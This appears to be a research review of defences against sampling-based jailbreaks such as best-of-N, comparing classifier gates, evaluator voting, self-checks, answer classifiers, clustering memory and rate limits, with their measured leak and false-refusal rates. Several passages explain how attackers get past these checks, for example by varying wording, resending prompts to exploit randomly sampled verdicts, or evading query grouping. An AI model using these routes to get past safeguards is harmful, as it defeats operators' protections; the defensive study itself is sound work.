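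Their experiments also show that a guard can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When they trained guards towards the average score of each set of paraphrases, verdicts changed less often, but the scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell. A guard that passed every prompt would give an attacker no inconsistent verdicts to exploit, but it would also block nothing. They got better results with a more cautious target, usually below the middle of the scores.

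Other guards respond to other kinds of changes to the input. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check the actions of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). They rewrote or translated the user's request but left the proposed action untouched, so a changed verdict could only come from the request or from the guard's own inconsistency. They measured that inconsistency with a placebo that changed only the spacing.

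Six kinds of English rewording, including typing errors, had little effect on general-purpose models acting as guards. Each model's rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than under the placebo. Translation had a larger effect on many of the smaller guards, and one with four billion parameters changed 11% of its verdicts when the request was in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, and even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request.

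These guards judge actions, and for most of them the request is only background, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a prompt classifier would perform. The placebo is still useful for any gate, because without one an experimenter can mistake a classifier's random changes of verdict for a response to the attacker's alterations.

### Separating the encoding from the variation

The code-style and character-noise attacks differ both in the form of the request and in whether the prompt changes between draws, so comparing them can't show which difference matters to a gate. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The first resends the plain request unchanged. The second puts each prompt from the paraphrase attack into the code-style template, so the wording inside the program changes on every draw.

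The table gives the number of behaviours broken within 100 draws, out of 100.

| Form of the request | Wording | No defence | Llama Guard 3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Fixed | 52 | 5 |
| Plain | Varied | 69 | 52 |
| Code-style | Fixed | 95 | 13 |
| Code-style | Varied | 99 | 57 |

Varying the wording inside the code-style template raised the number of behaviours broken behind Llama Guard 3 from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (95% interval 34 to 54). Without a defence, the same change added only four behaviours, which suggests that it helped almost entirely by getting past the classifier.

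Adding the code-style encoding to prompts that already varied had a much smaller effect, from 52 to 57. The interval for that difference runs from −8 to 17. The encoding may therefore add nothing, or it may add a substantial number of behaviours that an experiment of this size could not detect. (A self-check, in which the target itself judges the request, showed the opposite pattern in the same experiment.)

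These comparisons varied only the wording, and other kinds of variation may help less. A character-noise attack also sends 100 different prompts, but it broke only 16 behaviours behind the same gate. The experiment did not include WildGuard, where noise is the stronger of the two, so it does not show whether varying the wording of a code-style prompt would help as much there.

The first row of the table also shows roughly what the defence could achieve if its normaliser worked perfectly and the attacker could only resend the plain request. Behind Llama Guard 3, resending it broke only 5 behaviours in 100 draws. The original argument for the defence is therefore right that a classifier protects well against repetition if it receives only one plain version of each request, but reducing the attacker's prompts to that version is difficult.

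### Beyond 100 draws

The evidence on how protection changes with N comes from one target, Llama-3.1-8B, and three gates built from two classifiers. The admission counts are better supported, because they were almost the same with two other targets. No gate test used more than 100 draws, though Hughes and colleagues' original attack used up to 10,000.

For a fixed prompt, a longer run would probably add little. WildGuard admitted 60 code-style behaviours and the attack broke 58 of them, so more draws could break at most two more as long as the verdicts stay the same. Character noise has no such ceiling. Behind the WildGuard gate, it had broken 36% of behaviours after 10 draws and 78% after 100, and seven behaviours had yet to get through at all.

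The forecasting methods developed for undefended models fit this problem poorly. Feng and colleagues use a Beta distribution that gives every request a nonzero chance of breaking, so their forecast always approaches 100% as attempts accumulate. That is wrong for a fixed prompt that a consistent gate blocks every time. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the method to allow for unbreakable behaviours, but their version failed against SAGE, and they did not test it on a gate.

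Even a better-chosen curve would have little data to constrain it. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows that growth at large N depends on how many requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt. A hundred draws are too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand chance from zero. But an operator can measure a gate's admissions at large N instead of forecasting them, by generating thousands of altered prompts per behaviour and running only the classifier on them. This requires no answers from the target and no judge.

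## Screens in which a language model gives the verdict

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are models retrained to label text. An operator can instead ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful, which needs no labelled training data and lets the operator change the policy by rewriting the question. Some older evidence suggests that general models are better at recognising disguised harmful requests. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that they still recognised such requests after an attacker appended strings of optimised nonsense, whereas Llama Guard and commercial moderation services failed.

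### DATDP

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) present DATDP, a screen designed specifically against best-of-N. A separate evaluator model reads each prompt before the target model does. The evaluator is instructed to judge whether the prompt calls for anything dangerous or looks like an attempt to trick or jailbreak a model. It writes out its reasoning and ends with "yes" or "no".

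An evaluator can give different answers to the same prompt, so DATDP runs it several times on each one, 25 times with Llama-3-8B and five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more consistent. Each "yes" adds 2 to the score and each "no" subtracts 1, and the program discards replies that end in neither. DATDP blocks the prompt if the score is positive, which happens when more than a third of the votes are "yes". That takes at least 9 votes out of 25, or 2 out of 5.

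Voting makes the verdict stricter and more consistent. If Llama votes "yes" on a prompt half the time, one vote would block it half the time, but 25 votes block it about 95% of the time. If Llama votes "yes" only a fifth of the time, 25 votes block the prompt about 5% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues found that 12 votes worked nearly as well as 25.

DATDP was tested on three sets of prompts. Two were random samples of 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures from a best-of-N run on Llama-3-8B, which tried 5,000 altered versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests. Of these 795,000 attempts, 26,946 succeeded. The third set was 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues had published. The table gives the share of each set that DATDP blocked.

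| Dataset | Prompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as evaluator | Llama-3-8B as evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 159 | 100% | 98.74% |
| Published jailbreaks | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Replicated jailbreaks | 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Replicated failures | 1,000 | 99.50% | 100% |
| Random altered requests | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Ordinary prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.40% |

The two evaluators refused only one ordinary prompt between them, a question about meeting women nearby. Because the test used only 250 prompts, the 95% interval for Llama's rate of wrong refusals extends up to 2.2%.

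The randomly altered requests allow the closest comparison with the classifier gates. Each request had ten versions. With either evaluator, only one version of one request got through (0.06% of prompts). Llama Guard 3 alone let through 2.6% of noisy prompts in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Part of that gap may come from the strength of the alterations, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.4 and Armstrong and colleagues set to 0.25.

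### Can the evaluator read what the target reads?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a jailbreak prompt is hard to hide from the evaluator because the target must understand it well enough to give a harmful answer, and a prompt the target can understand is one the evaluator can understand too. Their best evidence is that Llama-3-8B, as evaluator, blocked 99.8% of a sample of prompts that had jailbroken the same model as target.

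However, an evaluator can understand a request and still judge it harmless. The two undisguised HarmBench requests that the Llama evaluator passed were for slanted political articles. The argument is also weaker when the target is more capable than the evaluator, because the target may understand prompts that the evaluator cannot. WildGuard, a retrained language model, passed 44.7% of noisy prompts, many of which the target could understand well enough to answer.

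The question given to the evaluator may matter as much as the evaluator's reading ability. DATDP has the evaluator check for jailbreak attempts as well as danger, and scrambled text looks like a jailbreak attempt. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that alterations make a prompt more suspicious, since the Llama evaluator missed a larger share of plain requests than of altered ones. They did not alter any of the 250 ordinary prompts, so the test does not show how often DATDP would refuse a harmless user who types badly. The test also included no paraphrases or code-style prompts.

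### What a small leak amounts to

A sampling attack can produce so many successful jailbreaks that a screen stopping 99.8% of them still lets dozens through. If the Llama evaluator had missed 0.2% of the 26,946 successes in the replication, about 54 would have remained. Using the reported 95% interval for the blocking rate, 99.28% to 99.98%, the number remaining would be between 5 and 194. These counts are calculated from the paper's figures, because Armstrong and colleagues tested samples and did not run the whole attack through DATDP.

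The 54 successes could all come from one request, or from 54 different requests out of the 159. The misses seem to cluster, since three of the seven altered prompts that the Claude evaluator missed in total were versions of the same three-word request for racist text. DATDP may therefore protect most requests very well and a few poorly.

The 0.2% comes from only two prompts, and at least one of the answers was of doubtful use to a criminal. When asked where to find workshops that dismantle stolen cars in Johannesburg, the target model listed the city's Chamber of Commerce among the organisations to contact. Llama-3-8B also judged which answers counted as successes, so some of the 26,946 successes may have been equally poor answers.

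Armstrong and colleagues expect DATDP to stop a constant share of prompts however long an attack runs, which would make best-of-N roughly 500 times harder. On that assumption, an attacker with 10,000 draws would do about as well as one with 20 draws against an undefended model. In the curve fitted to Hughes and colleagues' results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coverage is near 25% at 20 draws and 78% at 10,000. This would be a large improvement, though coverage would still rise with further attempts. The estimate also assumes that prompts get past DATDP at the same rate for every request, which is doubtful because the misses were clustered.

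Armstrong and colleagues also tried having the evaluator check the target's answers instead of the prompts. It blocked only 760 of the 1,000 answers to the replicated jailbreaks. But it blocked the answers to all three prompts in that sample that one or another of the prompt evaluators had missed, so they suggest checking both prompts and answers.

### Who judges, and when

Zhang and colleagues cite DATDP but did not test it. They tested three other defences in which a language model gives the verdict.

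| Defence | Which model judges | What it judges | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATDP | A separate evaluator, by vote | The prompt | Before the target runs |
| SAGE | The target | The prompt | In the same reply as the answer |
| LLM Self Defense | The target, in a second call | The target's reply | After the target has answered |
| SelfDefend | A separate "shadow" model | The prompt | While the target is answering |

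Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) introduced SAGE in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* They noticed that models often recognise a jailbreak when asked about it, yet comply when they simply receive it. Qwen2.5-7B identified 84% of the prompts from one attack as harmful but resisted only 8% of them. SAGE therefore puts an instruction before every request. In one continuous reply, the target model looks for harmful content, checks whether a harmful task is hidden inside an innocent one, and then either refuses or helps.

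Ding and colleagues report that SAGE stopped 99% of attacks on average, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stayed at 93%, while the average rating of general answers fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5.

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) checks the target model's output by asking a language model, which can be another copy of the target, whether the text is harmful. Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of its own harmless answers when this question came before the text, but 9% when it came after. The test used only 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models.

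Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced *SelfDefend*, which sends the prompt to the target model and a shadow model at the same time. The target starts writing, but the system withholds its output until the shadow model has checked the prompt and detected no problem. If the shadow model detects one, the user gets a refusal. For a harmless prompt, the shadow model has to write little more than "No", so over 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay in three of the four arrangements they tried.

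Wang and colleagues found that a model can also be worse at recognising harmful prompts than at resisting them. They asked GPT-3.5 to point out the harmful part of prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves fluent jailbreaks, and it let 96% of them through. As a target, it had answered only 90%. When they asked it to summarise the user's intent before judging, it let 35% through. GPT-4 let only 1% through with the first question. A general model can therefore be a poor screen if the question does not suit it.

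### Verdicts that an attacker can retry

If a model samples its verdict afresh each time, an attacker can gain by resending the same prompt. Suppose the target, under SAGE, judges a prompt harmful 95 times in 100. The attacker then has a 5% chance of a "harmless" verdict on one attempt and a 99.4% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts. A screen that always returns its most likely verdict would block all 100 attempts.

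DATDP's voting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the Llama evaluator votes "yes" on a prompt 80% of the time, the chance that a fresh set of 25 votes passes the prompt is less than one in a million. But if it votes "yes" half the time, each set has about a 5% chance of passing the prompt, and someone who sent the same prompt 100 times would almost certainly get it through. Storing the first verdict for each text and reusing it would prevent this.

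Zhang and colleagues measured how much SAGE loses to retries by changing the temperature of the target. They sent code-style prompts with fixed wording 100 times each, first at temperature 1 and then at 0. With SAGE the change removes the randomness from both the verdict and the answer. Without a defence it removes only the randomness in the answer, so they used the undefended target as a control. Their measure is

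(1 − D₀/D₁) − (1 − U₀/U₁)

where D₁ and D₀ are the numbers of behaviours broken with the defence at temperatures 1 and 0, and U₁ and U₀ are the same numbers without it. For SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, coverage fell from 59 to 16, a drop of 73%. The control fell from 96 to 83, or 14%. The difference is 59 percentage points. In the table, each cell shows behaviours broken at temperature 1 and then at 0, out of 100, with this difference in brackets.

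| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 (59) | 12 → 0 (76) | 17 → 1 (82) | 25 → 14 (29) |
| LLM Self Defense | 88 → 43 (38) | 58 → 31 (23) | 97 → 77 (8) | Not run |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 (25) | 21 → 17 (−5) | 20 → 16 (8) | 18 → 15 (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 9 → 6 (20) | 10 → 9 (−14) | 9 → 7 (10) | Not run |

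On the three smaller targets, SAGE depended on sampling much more than SelfDefend did. On the 70-billion-parameter model the difference was in the same direction, but its 95% interval includes zero. LLM Self Defense also has the target give the verdict, but in a separate call, and its figures are well below SAGE's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from combining the verdict and the answer in one reply, and recommend a separate screening call without randomness. They did not measure how much time or computing power this would take, or how many requests it would wrongly refuse.

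One objection is that the result is true by definition, because SelfDefend's shadow model always runs at temperature 0 and so changing the target's temperature cannot affect its verdict. Zhang and colleagues reply that they were measuring the size of the effect, which the design does not determine. The extra drop with SAGE was between 1.9 and 6.8 times the drop in the undefended control, and they see nothing in SAGE's design that would have predicted this. They add that if SAGE failed only because of its instruction's wording, temperature would hardly matter, since the instruction is the same at both settings.

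The reply answers the charge of circularity, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. About half of undefended code-style draws succeed, so for many behaviours a harmful answer is also the most likely one and still appears at temperature 0. With SAGE, harmful answers are rare, so a hundred random draws can include one, but at temperature 0 the target gives its usual refusal. Any defence that makes harmful answers rare but not impossible could show a large drop for this reason. SelfDefend's 25-point drop on Llama-3.1-8B cannot come from a retried verdict, so the measure evidently reflects something else as well. A fairer control might be an undefended target with requests that it usually refuses. Zhang and colleagues describe the measure as sensitivity to temperature, not as a clean separation of causes.

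An operator who already runs SAGE may gain little from lowering the temperature only partway. In an earlier round on Llama-3.1-8B, the code-style attack succeeded on 67 behaviours at temperature 1 and 55 at temperature 0.5.

### How SAGE depends on the target

With SAGE, the number of broken behaviours ranged from 12 to 59 across the four targets, although all four were about equally easy to break without it. Zhang and colleagues found that, given the instruction, Gemma and Qwen explicitly refused 97% of the code-style draws, usually in a few lines. Llama-3.1-8B wrote long analyses of the request and explicitly refused only 33%. Llama-3.3-70B refused 70%, and its coverage also fell between the extremes.

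Zhang and colleagues found that SAGE became weaker on all four targets when they made the target state a verdict after its analysis, and also when they asked for a verdict with no analysis. They had predicted that both changes would help. The first change raised the number of broken behaviours on Qwen from 22 to 86. They conclude that SAGE works best when the target reasons in its own way, so an operator cannot assume that a result on one target will hold on another.

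A separate screen gives more predictable results than using the target as judge. SelfDefend blocked between 81% and 82% of code-style draws on each of three targets. LLM Self Defense, with the target as judge, blocked 56% on Llama, 19% on Qwen and 74% on Gemma. Qwen was among the models most likely to refuse under SAGE, but it was the least likely to flag its own finished answers as harmful.

### Opposite weaknesses

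SAGE and a classifier gate are weakest against different attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, character noise broke 3 of 100 behaviours, resending the plain request broke 7, and the code-style attack broke 67. Varying the wording inside the code-style prompts raised this to 74, but the interval for the increase includes zero. When Llama Guard 3 was used alone, varied wording weakened it far more than the encoding did.

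Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the two defences work. An attacker can probe the gate with many different texts, whereas SAGE gives the target one wrapped request, and the result depends on whether the target mishandles a request in that form. Llama-3.1-8B handles scrambled English well once SAGE has told it to look for harm, but sometimes completes a harmful program.

The code-style coverage of 67 is compatible with Ding and colleagues' claim of 99%. On a single draw, the code-style attack succeeded on 4.7% of behaviours. This is similar to the 2% that Ding and colleagues reported on the same target for CodeAttack, a name under which they cite two different papers. Repeated draws account for the rest of the 67. Code-style coverage was lower on the other targets, at 22 on both Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B and 15 on Gemma, where a second run gave 8.

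Many of these successes were also of little practical use. Zhang and colleagues had gpt-5-mini grade every harmful answer for specific, usable detail, such as named materials or a concrete procedure. By that standard, the code-style attack succeeded on 24 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B (down from 67), 8 on Qwen and 1 on Gemma. On the targets with enough successes to compare, the share of usable answers was similar without SAGE, so the drop can't be credited to SAGE.

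Because the two defences have opposite weaknesses, Zhang and colleagues suggest using both, though they did not test the combination. The gate would stop most fixed code-style prompts, and SAGE would handle the noise that gets past it. The combination is most in doubt against the varied code-style attack, which succeeded on more than half of the behaviours against each defence alone.

### Voting over paraphrases

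SemanticSmooth, from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), takes votes on several variants of a prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a language model paraphrases the prompt five times, the target answers each paraphrase, an internal judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the majority verdict determines the outcome. Paraphrasing might undo scrambled spelling, which the four-step normaliser leaves in place.

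The paraphrase-based defence gave only modest protection against repeated attempts. With it in place, character noise broke 67 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, down from 89, and 84 on Qwen, down from 92. The code-style attack broke 93 on Llama, down from 95, although the share of successful draws fell from 50% to 33%. The defence did more on Gemma, where it reduced the number of behaviours broken by the code-style attack from 97 to 54. Because the paraphrases are random, each resend also gives the attacker five new ones.

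Zhang and colleagues report that they gave the internal judge the original, undisguised request along with each answer. An operator under attack would not have that request, so the defence would probably do worse in deployment.

### Judges with a certified error rate

A general model can also serve as a deterministic judge, and an operator can then choose its instructions by measurement. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* describes a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The operator sets a limit on the share of attacks that the judge may miss, say 10%. A language model proposes instructions, and the method tests them on held-out attacks. It uses the number of misses to calculate an upper bound on the true miss rate, and accepts the instructions only if that bound is within the limit. Among the accepted instructions, it picks those that let through the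 largest share of harmless text. The probability that their true miss rate is within the limit is at least 90%.

The experiments include a best-of-N test on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a document that a model will read. The researchers created up to 100 variants of each of 30 such documents, using character noise, look-alike letters, padding and other changes. GPT-4o-mini acted as judge. With instructions from MIPROv2, a standard tool that optimises average accuracy, it let through at least one variant of 80% of the documents within 40 attempts. With instructions certified at 10% by CRISP, the paper's adaptive search method, it did so for at most 7% of the documents (two of the 30) within 100 attempts.

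The sample is small, so two out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The strict instructions also led the judge to pass only 58% of harmless documents on the ordinary test set. It passed 86% when the limit was 20%, but the paper's account of the best-of-N test gives no result for that limit.

The certificate covers a single attack drawn at random from the same population as the held-back examples. It does not cover repeated attempts, as the paper acknowledges. Like per-draw success, a 10% miss rate could mean that the same few attacks always pass or that every attack has a small chance with each new variant. Repetition helps the attacker only in the second case. To certify a judge against 100 attempts, an operator would have to count each attack together with its 100 variants as one example, and the guarantee would then cover only attackers who generate their variants in the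 same way.

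## Checks that look beyond a single prompt

A gate that classifies a single prompt uses neither the target model's answer nor the user's earlier queries, and both omissions help a sampling attack. Operators can check answers as well as prompts, since a scrambled request can pass for harmless when the answer to it is plainly harmful. They can also keep a record of earlier queries, because a prompt that seems merely odd on its own looks much more suspicious as the eightieth version of one request.

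### Checking the answer

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first built a defence around a classifier that scored each incoming prompt. Only the prompts it flagged got extra protection, so that harmless requests would pass through untouched. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 HarmBench requests as safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks. The team removed the classifier because every harmful request it missed reached the target model with no defence.

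The final design applies the same steps to every request. Before the target model runs, a program puts markers around the user's message, adds an instruction to treat the marked text as data and not as instructions (a technique known as spotlighting), and adds a reminder to behave safely. After the target answers, the same model judges whether the answer is harmful, in a new context that doesn't include the prompt. If it is, the user gets a refusal. The judgement is a single word, so it takes far less time to generate than the answer.

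Bayoumi and colleagues tested this on two open models, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with another language model as the attacker, which had ten attempts and rewrote its prompt after each failure. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The harmless prompts were 250 from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

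| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: one attempt | Ten attempts | Harmless refused | Llama-3.1-8B: one attempt | Ten attempts | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 9.6 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 8.0 |
| Safety reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 19.6 | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25.6 |

The team separated the layers' effects only in the single-attempt test. On Qwen, the input measures alone cut attack success from 34.0% to 18.3%, and adding the answer check cut it to 9.7%. On Llama, success fell from 21.7% to 6.0% and then to 4.0%. The input measures produced the larger reduction, but combining two of them was barely better than using spotlighting alone, so most of the gain from layering came from the answer check.

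Bayoumi and colleagues attribute most of the wrong refusals to the input measures, because the answer check caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. However, the undefended models already refused 24 and 20 of the same prompts, so the defence added 25 refusals on Qwen and 44 on Llama. The answer check therefore probably caused more than half of the added refusals on Qwen, though it caused few of those on Llama.

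Most of the attacker's gain came from retrying rather than from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, the attacker got 48 past the layered defence when it could read the target's replies and 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. The result is therefore relevant to best-of-N, which also doesn't use failed replies to shape its next attempt.

The layered defence held up much better on Llama than on Qwen, and the quality of the answer check may be one reason. Zhang and colleagues also found Qwen poor at judging its own output. An operator could have a separate model check the answers.

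An answer check also changes what the attacker gains by resending a prompt. An input gate gives a fixed code-style prompt the same verdict every time, but the target model writes a new answer on each draw. If the attacker sends the prompt a hundred times, the answer check may have to judge a hundred different answers, and the attack succeeds if the check misses one harmful answer.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

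Some answers look harmful only to a reader who knows the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They generated the training data from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. The answer classifier reassesses the answer as the target model writes it and can stop the model mid-sentence.

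In a sample of prompts from people paid to break an early version of the classifiers, 14% succeeded against the model's own training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much to deploy. Anthropic reports that an improved version lowered the success rate on a separate set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs.

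*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around this pair. Some scattered a request through a longer harmless text, and others had the model answer in substitute terms, such as calling chemicals food flavourings. The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in that context as the target model writes it.

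This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, which two changes then reduced. First, a small classifier read everything and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Then, in the final system, a probe replaced the small classifier. The probe applies a simple formula to the target's internal activity, which the target computes anyway, so it adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the scores from both.

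The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (prompt and answer classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
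| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and clear. Anthropic puts the final system's compute at about 1% of what Claude Opus 4 uses. The robustness ranking is much less certain because the counts are so small. For one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of the other three systems. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop from the older pair in the table is only about a third.

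The testers were looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. These are much harder to find than the single success a sampling attack needs. Nobody found one for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Like the classifier that Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned, the probe decides which traffic gets closer attention, and an exchange it misses never reaches the larger classifier. The probe is safer because it keeps reading while the target answers, which gives it more than one chance to detect harm, and because it can flag exchanges much more readily. A flag sends the exchange to the larger classifier rather than triggering a refusal. An operator needs access to the target's internal activity to copy this design,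 so anyone who uses a model through a company's interface cannot do so.

Anthropic's later releases show how much false alarms matter once a system is in use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, a less capable model answered the queries that the safeguards caught. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

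Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure doesn't settle whether the classifier would stop a sampling attack, because even a 1% chance of success per attempt can add up over a hundred attempts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

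### Remembering earlier queries

All the checks so far assess each exchange by itself. A sampling attack leaves a pattern across exchanges, because it sends many versions of one request in a short time. A "stateful" defence keeps records of earlier queries and uses them to assess the next one. These records have to cover all users if the attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of this kind in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. A classifier first checks each query alone. A second program then turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar queries have similar lists. The defence adds the query to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is similar enough. Once a group has five distinct queries, another language model assesses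 whether a sample of them, taken together, looks like an attack. If it does, the defence blocks every later query that falls into the group.

The team used 35 HarmBench behaviours, most chosen because they are hard to get past a classifier. An attack succeeded if the defence let the harmful request through, regardless of how a target model might have answered, so the percentages below are admission rates. PAIR has a language model revise its prompt after each failure, while Boundary Point Jailbreaking runs a longer automated search. The best-of-N attack here used new text written by a language model instead of character noise.

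| Attack | Queries allowed per behaviour | Classifier alone | With grouping | With grouping, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 4,800 | 60% | 11% | Not reported |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% | 100% |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 250,000 | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |

Grouping therefore hardly works against attackers who plan for it, though it works well against those who ignore it. The adapted attacks did not depend on knowing the defence's exact settings. One of them also got 94% of behaviours past a second design, which compared queries in three ways and examined groups of groups.

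Some of the advantage may shift between attacker and defender as both improve. Tuning PAIR without aiming it at the grouping raised its success rate to about 26%, and to 49% with ten times as many queries. A better classifier prompt then reduced the tuned attack's success rate to zero. An adapted version of PAIR still succeeded on 87% of behaviours against the improved defence.

Grouping also raised the share of harmless queries refused from 0.35% with the classifier alone to 3.5%. Many people ask similar questions, and once the defence blocks a group, it refuses every query that falls into it. The rate would probably be higher in real traffic, because Sabolić and colleagues had removed borderline prompts from their harmless set. An attacker can also cause these refusals on purpose. The team raised the share of harmless queries refused by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, about 0.1%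 of the traffic.

The operator can adjust how similar two queries must be to share a group. A loose setting puts more harmless queries into groups that the defence later blocks, while a strict one splits an attack into groups too small to trigger an examination. Changing that minimum size mostly affected the running cost and had little effect on false alarms.

Two attacks from the gate tests would pose particular problems for this defence. The defence does not count an exact repeat as a new group member, so an attacker could resend one code-style prompt a hundred times without bringing a group to five. A simple counter of identical prompts could fix that. The defence's success against character noise depends on whether the program that represents meaning treats scrambled versions of a request as similar, which Sabolić and colleagues did not test. A normaliser cannot make the versions identical,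 but it might help because grouping only requires them to be close.

The results do not cover every kind of memory. The defence built by Sabolić and colleagues had no information about accounts and used general-purpose models rather than classifiers trained for the task.

### What limits on attempts change

Coverage grows with the number of draws, so an operator can also protect a model by making draws scarce. An attacker with A accounts, each allowed R messages a day, can make

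N = A × R × D

draws in D days. With a limit of 100 messages a day, 10,000 draws take one account 100 days, or 100 accounts one day. A daily limit alone therefore delays a patient attacker and does little against one with many accounts.

A cap on attempts at the same request would do more. With the WildGuard gate in place, character noise broke 36% of behaviours within 10 draws and 78% within 100, so a cap of 10 would cut the number broken by more than half. But the operator can only apply the cap after recognising the attempts as versions of one request, which is the grouping problem again.

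Account monitoring can avoid this problem by counting blocked prompts, whatever they ask for. Suppose the operator suspends an account at its third blocked prompt, and the gate passes a share q of the attacker's prompts independently. On average, the account then gets

3q / (1 − q)

prompts past the gate before it closes. Llama Guard 3 passed 2.6% of noisy prompts, which gives 0.08, so the attacker would use up about 12 accounts for each prompt that got through. WildGuard passed 44.7%, which gives 2.4 prompts per account. Suspension thus adds a great deal to a gate that catches most attempts and much less to a leaky one. The averages hide the requests on which a classifier does badly, and a code-style prompt that the gate always passes would never trigger a suspension.

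Honest users would eventually break the same rule, because a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.35% of harmless prompts would block someone three or four times in a thousand messages. The operator could count only blocks within a short period, or respond with stricter checks instead of a suspension. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, note that providers may already apply stronger filters to accounts with repeated violations. Such a response also makes commercial models harder to study, because the defence can change during an experiment.

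Neither limits nor monitoring help once someone has downloaded an open model, since that person can run it without the operator's checks.

### Combining checks

Adding a check helps most when it catches attacks the others miss. Bayoumi and colleagues found that the safety reminder and spotlighting missed many of the same attacks. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting also got past the reminder. Both defences rely on the target model obeying an added instruction. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier agreed less often than those of two external classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

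Luo and Han tested combinations more widely, starting from 19 attacks and 15 defences. They counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded within a fixed budget of 5 to 80 queries, depending on the type of attack. The table shows three combinations they recommend. The reductions in attack success were measured on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the wrong refusals were measured with XSTest on two newer ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

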